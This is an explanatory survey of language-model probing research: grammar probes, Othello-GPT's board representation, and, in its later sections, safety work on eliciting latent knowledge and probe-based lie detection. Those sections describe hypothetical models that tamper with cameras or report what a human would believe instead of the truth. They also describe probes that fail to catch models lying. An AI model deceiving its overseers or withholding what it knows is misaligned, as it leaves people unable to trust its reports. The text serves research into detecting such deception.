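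In *What if This Modified That?* (2021), Tucker, Qian and Levy used sentences with two possible parses, like "The chef saw the waiter and the cook ___ angry." The gap needs a singular verb if the chef saw the waiter, and the cook was angry. It needs a plural verb if the chef saw that the waiter and the cook were both angry. They trained probes on parse trees, much as Hewitt and Manning had, then altered the model's vectors until the probe's output matched the parse they wanted, and had the model fill the gap.

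With probes trained on the distances between words in the parse tree, the model's predictions changed as expected from the grammar. Editing vectors towards the plural parse at any layer from 6 to 14 made plural words significantly more likely. At layers 4 to 21, this edit made plural words more likely than the edit towards the singular parse did. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, in which a noun could be either the object of one verb or the subject of the next. In those sentences, the edit changed the probability of an adverb.

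Using probes trained on each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect on the model's predictions, although depth was one of the two properties Hewitt and Manning had recovered from BERT. Distance probes with several layers worked better than linear ones. The linear structural probe therefore captures only part of the structure that affects the model's predictions. This fits Hewitt and Manning's expectation that their strict test would find less than a deeper probe.

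Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used their AlterRep method to change how a word's vector encodes one feature, whether the word lies inside a relative clause, while aiming to leave the rest of the vector alone. In "The chef that the waiters like ___ happy", the gap lies outside the clause "that the waiters like", so the verb should agree with "chef". A model that took the gap to be still inside the clause should lean towards agreeing with "waiters".

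BERT models of several sizes used information about clause boundaries in a way consistent with English grammar. The information also carried over to a considerable extent from one type of relative clause to others, so the models seem to have something like a general category of relative clause rather than a separate one for each type. This is the best early evidence that BERT uses sentence structure when it predicts words, because the edit targeted structure and the expected direction of the change was known in advance from English grammar.

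An edit of this type still depends on the method used to find the feature, and may also change other information that tends to occur with it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that avoids the probe by taking the direction of the edit from the language model's own word-prediction layer. This guarantees that the edit affects the model's predictions. But because the researcher has chosen the direction for its effect on the output, a change in the output is less surprising, and so is weaker evidence about what the model does without the edit.

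## 2020–2023: From grammar to the state of a game board

A network can represent a sentence's grammatical structure without representing the situation it describes. Suppose a story mentions a chest containing only a key, and the next sentence is "You pick up the key." The dependency tree of that sentence links "pick" to "you", "up" and "key", but it doesn't show that the chest is now empty. A reader needs to know this to see why "You take an apple out of the chest" can't come next. A sentence can also have an ordinary tree without describing any situation, like Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentence "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". So even a probe that recovered every link in every sentence wouldn't show whether the network keeps track of what is in the chest.

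### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning at all. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They accepted that such systems learn a good deal of grammar, and cited Hewitt and Manning's trees as evidence. Their argument rests on two definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

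$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of intentions that speakers communicate with them, and $M$ contains every pair of an expression and an intention it can convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. Text contains only members of $E$, so no amount of training on text gives the system any of the pairs in $M$.

They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, because A finds meaning in whatever the octopus sends. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one,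 because it doesn't know which things "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would do much better. That wouldn't refute their argument, because developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers and often on images, and Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from signals beyond text.

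The argument about reference in "Climbing towards NLU" is hard to dispute, because nothing in the messages connects the word "coconut" to actual coconuts. The paper's claim that, without that connection, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with new topics is weaker. The octopus could instead work out from the messages how ropes, sticks and coconuts behave, and compute new replies from that.

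Bender and Koller's discussion of computer code shows where the two sides disagree. They imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no examples of programs running, and then asked to run one. Colleagues had pointed out that GitHub's code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. But the tests are text like the rest of the code, and a network that works out what a program does will predict the expected output better, though it takes experiments to find out whether networks learn this way.

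Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, divide the subject differently, into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including how word meanings combine. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation as it changes. In people, these abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The areas that respond to sentences don't respond to arithmetic or computer code, and some people who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still play chess.

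Mahowald and colleagues judged that large language models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. One of their examples is a model that writes "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Their survey stops at GPT-4, so their judgement of functional competence may be out of date. Unlike Bender and Koller, they think a system trained on language could acquire functional competence, because people put so much of what they know into words. Under their distinction, the probes for parts of speech and parse trees tested formal competence, and a high score on them is little evidence of whether a network can follow a story.

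### Beakers, chests and keys

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) presented the experiments in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* as an empirical response to arguments like Bender and Koller's. The story of the key and the chest comes from this paper. Li, Nye and Andreas took two language models, BART and T5, which had learned mainly by restoring missing or damaged passages in large collections of text, and trained them further on two kinds of text about changing objects.

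In Alchemy, a text states what is in each of several beakers, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing. In TextWorld, a program generates adventure games in which a player takes actions such as opening chests and picking up keys. The models learned to predict how the text continues. In both cases a computer can work out the true state of every object at every point, so the researchers could check a probe's predictions exactly.

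They froze the models and trained a linear probe to classify statements about the final state as true or false. To judge whether the first beaker ended up with one unit of red, the probe received only the vectors for the words that described its initial contents. If the probe gets the final contents right, the model must have combined that description with the later instructions. It can do that because the encoders in BART and T5, like BERT, use the words before and after each word.

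The table gives the percentage of objects and of complete situations for which every statement was right. The row for models without pretraining shows the best result from several designs.

| | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, whole situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
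| Further training only, no pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Most of the gain comes from pretraining on general text, so T5 had learned something about following objects before any training on Alchemy or TextWorld. But the gain in Alchemy is modest. T5 beats an untrained network by about 11 points on single beakers, and even with the further training it gets the whole situation right only one time in seven. The results also leave some doubt about whether the models keep a separate record for each object. In Alchemy, the probe could recover a beaker's state only from the words about that beaker. In TextWorld, it did almost as well when it read an object's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen object.

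The intervention is better evidence. The researchers took two texts with the same opening description. The first ended by draining all of the first beaker, and the second by draining all of the second beaker. They kept the vectors from the first text but replaced those for the second beaker's description with the vectors from the second text. No real text had produced this mixture, which should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty. The model then generated the next instruction. With the mixed vectors, 75% of T5's instructions made sense if both beakers were empty, meaning that they didn't involve pouring from, mixing or draining either one. With the original vectors from the two texts, 38% and 29% did. BART's figures were 58% with the mixed vectors, and 20% and 16% with the original ones.

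So these models use the information about the beakers in their vectors when they generate text. The test was simple because a single instruction emptied each beaker, so the model never had to add up several changes. Li, Nye and Andreas point out that their situations contain only a handful of objects and are much simpler than Bender and Koller's catapult example. They claim that the models represent meaning only in a narrow sense, as a record of objects and their properties that researchers can read with a probe and edit.

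### A language model for Othello

This kind of research is easier with board games than with ordinary text, because a list of moves completely determines the state of the board, while text rarely determines the situation it describes. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves and found that the models mostly predicted legal moves, which suggested that they tracked the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the simpler game of Othello and examined the network's internals.

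In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If White plays C6, D5 lies between C6 and E4 and turns white again. The game record is then "C5 C6". D5 has changed colour twice although neither move names it, and a program has to work this out from the record to determine the legal moves.

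The researchers treated each game as a sentence and each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc as a word. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer Transformer of GPT's design with 512 numbers in each vector, to predict the next move from the moves before it. It received no information about the board, the colours or the rules, and had to learn even that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games between human players, with a fifth held back for testing. Another learned from 20 million games in which a computer had chosen legal moves at random.

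In games that weren't in the training data, the network trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. This excluded one of the four possible openings and a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games that opened with C5, this copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. It may have met some of the same positions through other orders of play, but it had never seen those sequences of moves. Othello-GPT clearly doesn't need a stored reply for every new input, as Bender and Koller's octopus was supposed to.

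### Probing for the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes misclassified at the best layer of each network. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
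| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Training seems to make little difference to a linear probe's error. But a probe with a hidden layer has an error of only 1.7% on the network trained on random games, or about one wrong square per board. Hewitt and Liang had shown that such a probe can learn a lot by itself, so this score alone would prove little. On the untrained network, however, the same probe did hardly better than the linear one. It couldn't work out the board from the moves alone, so the trained network must have done most of the calculation. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not linearly.

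### Changing a square

To test whether the network uses this board, they changed one square of it. They adjusted the vector for the latest move in small steps until the probe's output for that square switched to a different disc, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had corrected grammatical number in an LSTM. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers could restore the original disc from the unchanged vectors of earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last.

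If D5 changes from black back to white in the position after C5, White's legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 becomes illegal because White would no longer trap anything there. If the network uses its internal board, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. Li and colleagues scored each edit by taking as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then adding the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves missed. Predicting C6 instead of D3 here would count as two errors.

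They ran 1,000 such tests. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Another 1,000 tests used boards that can't occur in legal play. The D5 example is one of these, since Black can't play C5 without turning D5 black. In these tests, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The training data can't contain such boards, so the network couldn't have been repeating memorised continuations.

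Li and colleagues also used these edits to measure how much each square contributed to a prediction. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some strategy from human players.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

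A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could recover the board state after all. They used the same network and changed only the labels. Their probes classified each square as empty, "mine" (the colour of the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent's colour). The E5 disc in the example stays black throughout, but its label is "mine" before Black plays C5, "yours" before White plays C6, and "mine" again after that.

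| Probe | Squares identified correctly, best layer (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Linear, with black and white | 75.0 |
| Hidden layer, with black and white | 98.7 |
| Linear, with mine and yours | 99.6 |

A small calculation shows why the linear probe failed with the old labels. Suppose one entry of the vector, $m$, is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another, $p$, is 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black if $m$ and $p$ are equal and white if they differ. A linear probe computes a score $w_1 m + w_2 p + b$, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The scores of the two black cases add up to $2b$, and so do the scores of the two white cases, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply $m$ by $p$ and so separate the two colors.

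This also explains the linear probes' error rate. About 53% of squares are empty, and a linear probe can distinguish those from occupied ones. Guessing the colour of the other 47% would bring its accuracy to about 76%, close to what the linear probes scored in both studies.

The old labels came from the way people see the game. "Mine" and "yours" are more useful for predicting legal moves, since the same rule applies to both players, whatever their colour. Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They add that whether a code is linear can depend on which quantity one is looking for. A neuron that held the squared distance between two objects would be a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Hewitt and Manning's probe for parse trees also worked better with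 squared distances.

Researchers who can choose their labels freely may eventually find some that a probe can read, so a high score with new labels needs a further test. Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by editing the network with the probe's own directions. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the "mine" direction to the vector at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, p_{\text{mine}}$$

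This single addition worked about as well as the repeated steps in Li and colleagues' method, averaging 0.10 errors compared with 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the network's board and left 0.02 errors. Baldwin (2024) later rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also achieved nearly perfect edits.

Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, switching players each turn, which would let the network collect the information for "mine" and "yours". They could use linear probes to detect which discs had just changed colour, and editing that information changed the predicted moves.

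Their baseline for an untrained network is oddly low, at most 37%, which is below the 62% they got by always guessing the most common state of each square. Li and colleagues' untrained network had scored about 73%, and 99.6% is a very large gain even over that.

### One board model or many local rules?

The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it, but not how it works out the board from the moves. It may apply the same general rule for trapping discs everywhere, or it may have learned many narrow rules, each about a few squares, that together usually give the right board.

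Some of the evidence for narrow rules comes from Nanda and colleagues. If the network always worked out the board and then the legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, the middle of the game, they often found the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. The network still used the board even then, since edits to its internal board still worked (0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit). It seems to have more than one way of finding a legal move.

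*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 training programme under Nanda, makes the most detailed case for narrow rules by tracing what single neurons do. One early-layer neuron follows roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to similar rows elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the player about to move. Later layers correct the error. Other neurons respond to the stage of the game, regardless of which moves were played.

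The researchers also listed 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Single neurons in three of the later layers recognised three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle and later layers, apart from the last, made the corresponding move 1.5% less likely on average and left other moves nearly unchanged. The effect is specific but small, so it's weak evidence that any one neuron is important, though many overlapping rules would also produce small effects. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many narrow rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a general procedure.

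The network's design limits how it can track the board. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, and each update depends on the one before. A Transformer with eight layers can't do 60 such updates in sequence, so it has to work out the board from all the moves at once, in eight steps. A commenter on the report argued that a collection of rules that add and cancel evidence may be close to the best solution for such a network. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, written up from a bachelor's thesis, also describes many separate rules, but each is a version of the game's real rule for flipping discs. Each one checks whether a given number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction before a "yours" disc, which is the condition for those "mine" discs to change colour.

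Studies from 2025 don't settle the question. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They report that all seven reached up to 99% accuracy when matched with the board without supervision, and that the models learned very similar board features. They see this as considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the layout of the board. The result addresses the concern that the original finding was peculiar to one network, but a collection of narrow rules could produce the same board features. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* compares linear probes with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features out of a large set. It reports that probes mainly pick up features useful for classification, while autoencoders give a more robust view of how features combine.

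Whether a network like this has a world model therefore depends partly on the definition. If a world model is an internal record of the situation that the network uses to predict, Othello-GPT has one, however it computes that record. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats such cases as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour, with narrow rules explaining the rest.

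A program that applied the real rule would never choose an illegal move. On randomly chosen games, Othello-GPT chooses one about once in 10,000 predictions, or roughly once in 170 games. It may make many more errors in positions picked to be hard. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for such positions in chess. The researchers trained models on up to 16 million games, then used programs called adversaries to look for sequences of moves after which a model would make an illegal one. On ordinary test games, models trained on the smaller datasets had made legal moves about 95% to 97% of the time, and those trained on the larger ones did better. But for most models, at least one adversary succeeded close to 100% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models' implicit world models "are not sound". Chess has more complicated rules than Othello,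 so Othello-GPT might hold up better, but its low error rate on random games doesn't show that it would. Linzen and colleagues had found the same gap in subject-verb agreement, where models made few errors on average but more on hard cases.

### What a game can show about text

Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn to represent a situation by predicting sequences that never describe it. This refutes the general claim that prediction can only produce memorised patterns of form, but not Bender and Koller's point about reference. The lists of moves never mention colours, so they would stay the same if everyone swapped the words "black" and "white". Othello-GPT could learn how the two sides relate to each other and to the squares, but it couldn't learn from its training which side people call black.

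Concluding that language models learn about the world in the same way is a bigger step. In Othello, the moves so far determine the whole board, and the board determines which moves are legal next. A network trained on random games only has to predict legal moves, so a more accurate representation of the board helps with every prediction. But a model can predict most words in a text fairly well without knowing exactly where everything is. Writers also leave things out, make mistakes and lie, and in TextWorld the text leaves many facts undetermined until the player opens the right door.

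The championship games are a little more like text, because people played them with a purpose and there were far fewer of them. The network trained on them made illegal predictions 500 times as often as the one trained on random games, and even the better probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong. The datasets differ in both size and kind, so it's unclear which difference caused the decline. Li, Hopkins and colleagues left open whether their results carry over to natural language, and proposed building up to it through language models whose training text includes records of games. Other researchers later looked for maps, taxi routes and planetary orbits in larger models.

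A game is also easier to study than text. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and its rules determine exactly what a network would need to represent. Even so, the first study used labels that hid the simple form of the network's board representation, and it took a second study to find better ones. Nobody has a complete list of the things a text could be about, so when a probe fails on a language model, the reason may only be that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

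## 2019–2023: How reading internal representations became part of AI safety

Othello has fixed rules, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues could check their probes' reading of every square. AI safety researchers wanted to read things much harder to check, especially whether a model's internal representations contradict what it writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued that ordinary training can lead a model to represent truth, "since truth is a useful feature for many tasks". The Stanford NLP Group had made the same argument about grammar with its example of the chef and the store.

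The table lists the steps needed to get from grammar probes to a lie detector, and how well the probing experiments support each one.

| Step | Support from the probing experiments |
| --- | --- |
| Training on text leaves structure in the vectors that nobody labelled | Good, for grammar and for the Othello board |
| A simple probe can read this structure | Good, although the probe does some of the work |
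| The structure includes whether a statement is true | None from grammar, a little from T5's record of beakers and chests |
| The vectors stay right when the model's output is wrong | A little |
| Researchers can find the right feature without knowing the answers | Almost none |
| A model's lies and aims are as readable as its grammar | None |

Support for the fourth step comes from results like the one on Basque, where probes largely recovered the right grammatical case even when the LSTM predicted the wrong suffix. But that LSTM failed to use information it had, which is different from learning to write something false. The fifth step is new. Nearly every probe so far had learned from labels supplied by linguists or a game program. Amnesic probing had also shown that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's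 aims.

### Two groups of researchers

The connection between the papers on BERT and later safety research was indirect. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that worked on similar problems with little contact.

The first grew out of natural language processing and produced most of the work on probes for grammar. Its first workshop, BlackboxNLP, took place in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference in computational linguistics had a track for it.

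The second line of work came from computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and were then the usual way to interpret a network. The term first appeared in public in a series of online articles by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. The series opened with *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah and colleagues set out to explain a network's neurons through its weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez and colleagues trace this work back to a 2014 study that found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier and detectors for more complex patterns in the deeper ones. They add that researchers often treated the vision and language work separately.

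In 2021 some of the same researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. They compared their aim to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Many who joined them came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether. They joined because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models could reduce it. Until mid-2023 these researchers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against publishing at all in case the findings sped up dangerous capabilities. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many researchers in the older community didn't know the new one existed.

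On language, the newcomers' goals and methods largely continued the older work, including its arguments about correlation and causation. Members of the older community complained about this. In 2023 Belinkov, whose review of probing classifiers set out many of the known pitfalls, wrote on social media that a new paper on controlling models through their representations had ignored about five years of relevant research. Saphra is an author of both histories, so they are not independent accounts, but the citations in three of the main papers on reading truth from language models fit them:

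- Burns and colleagues cite none of the 2018–2019 probing papers. They cite work on truthful AI, and they compare one of their methods to a 2016 study of gender bias in fixed word vectors.
- Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit the probe itself to a 2016 paper on linear classifier probes and cite none of the work on grammar.
- Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite Li, Nye and Andreas on beakers and chests and the first Othello paper, but neither Hewitt and Manning nor Tenney and colleagues.

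The last case is indirectly linked to the earlier probing papers, because Li, Nye and Andreas were answering arguments like those of Bender and Koller, who had cited Hewitt and Manning's trees. All three papers train classifiers on a frozen network's vectors, as the earlier papers did, so the earlier work may have influenced them even where they don't cite it. But the motive came from worries about AI risk, and the probing results for grammar are better described as support for the hope than as its source.

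### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published a report on a specific problem that safety researchers had in mind, which it called eliciting latent knowledge. In the report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so the results look good on screen whatever is really happening.

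"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) uses the example of a vault with a diamond in it. A thief takes the diamond and feeds the cameras a recording of it in place, so the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. A model that predicts well may still represent the theft internally, because the theft affects what happens next. The model's latent knowledge is the information about the theft that it holds but doesn't report.

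Training the model by rewarding right answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" does not guarantee that it will report what is true, because it would earn the same reward by reporting what a person watching the screen would believe.

| Situation | On the screen | True answer | What a viewer would believe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
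| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

The strategies give different answers only in the third row. If labelers include such cases without noticing the fake, they will label them "yes" and reward the wrong strategy. If they leave such cases out, training does not favor the truthful strategy, a point the blog Astral Codex Ten makes about question-answering models in general. McCoy and colleagues had found a real case of this kind of failure in BERT, which relied on word overlap.

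A probe trained on human labels has the same weakness, since it could learn to read "what a viewer would believe" from the model's vectors. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Othello-GPT gave a small example a year later, when researchers looked for black and white discs in a network that stored them as "mine" and "yours". They could find the mistake because they knew the true board, but nobody knows the true state of the vault.

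The vault is a thought experiment, and the researchers were looking for a method that would work in the worst case. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the center reported that for every training strategy it had considered, it could describe a model that would give bad answers to simple questions "despite knowing better". It also said that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

### Answering questions without labels

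Burns and colleagues treated the problem as an experimental one. Instead of telling the probe which statements are true, they looked for a feature of the vectors that behaves as truth should. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works like this:

1. Write out each yes-no question with both answers, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run a frozen language model on both texts and store the vector for the last token of each.
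3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability that the text is true.

Without labels, the probe learns by minimising this quantity, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

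Here $p^+$ is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the probability it gives to the "No" text. The first part is small when the two add up to 1, because a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. A probe could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second part penalises it for being unsure. For the question about cats, some possible values are:

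| Probe's verdict | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First part | Second part | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats are mammals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both answers are true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Both answers are false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Cats are not mammals | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same total, so the method can sort answers into two groups but can't tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling of the groups gave the higher accuracy on the test. They suggested that one could in principle identify the true group without labels, because joining a statement from each group with "and" should always produce a false statement.

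They tested six models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of five models, compared with 50% for guessing. It leaves out the sixth, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets.

| Model | Model's own answers | Probe without labels | Probe with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
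| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The probe without labels was on average 4 points more accurate than the models' own answers, and most of the gain came from T5 and GPT-J. It was still 12.5 points less accurate than a probe that had labels, so the vectors held much more information than it extracted. It did worst on GPT-J, the only model in the table that works purely by next-word prediction, as most current chatbots do. But a probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other question sets, so it had picked up something more general than a feature of reviews.

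To see whether the probe could disagree with the model's output, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers in front of each question, such as a life expectancy of 10 years in the United States. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence about lying. The other models' accuracy hardly dropped, and putting correct answers in front of the question had a similar effect to putting absurd ones there, so the extra text may have confused UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues say they didn't test the method on models that actively lie because they knew of no suitable test.

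They also tried a method that doesn't use the fact that exactly one of the two answers is true. For each question, they took the difference between the "Yes" and "No" vectors, found the direction in which these differences varied most, and split the questions by their position along it. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one point less than the full method, so nearly all of the success came from pairing each question with both answers.

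### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this method and an earlier one by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on statements labelled true or false. They reported in a summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, that both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways" on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for example, failed on statements containing the word "not". Such a probe may have learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which would lead it to label "Paris is in France" correctly but also to label "Paris is not in France" as true.

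Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that better engineering was unlikely to help, since many features other than truth are consistent in the way Burns and colleagues required. They didn't conclude that language models have no beliefs, and they thought the popular arguments that models can't have beliefs rest on a philosophical mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, turned the objection about consistency into a proof. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text the probability $h$ and the "No" text the probability $1 - h$. Its loss is

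$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0 + 0$$

which is the lowest possible. A probe that counts letters therefore scores as well as one that detects truth. The proof doesn't show that training would ever find such a probe, or that a linear probe could count letters. It shows that the loss can't be what leads the method to truth, so the result depends on which features stand out most in the vectors.

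Farquhar and colleagues tested whether contrast-consistent search finds whatever feature stands out most in the prompts. They asked Chinchilla, a next-word model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights, the method perfectly sorted the prompts by which of the two words had been added.

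In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then mostly recovered Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This result may be less interesting than it sounds because, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probe could have been detecting whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

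A third experiment avoided that problem because Alice never stated her opinion of the text being sorted. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabeled on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer, though they did well on other topics. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

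A probe trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the right answers were still in the vectors, but the attempts to find them without labels failed. Contrast-consistent search removes the most obvious difference between the two texts of a pair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

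Farquhar and colleagues expect better unsupervised methods to have the same problem. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. If usefulness for prediction is a reason to expect models to represent the truth, it is also a reason to expect them to represent many opinions. Recent evidence suggests that the problem extends to probes in general. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed on them.

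### True and false statements in Llama 2

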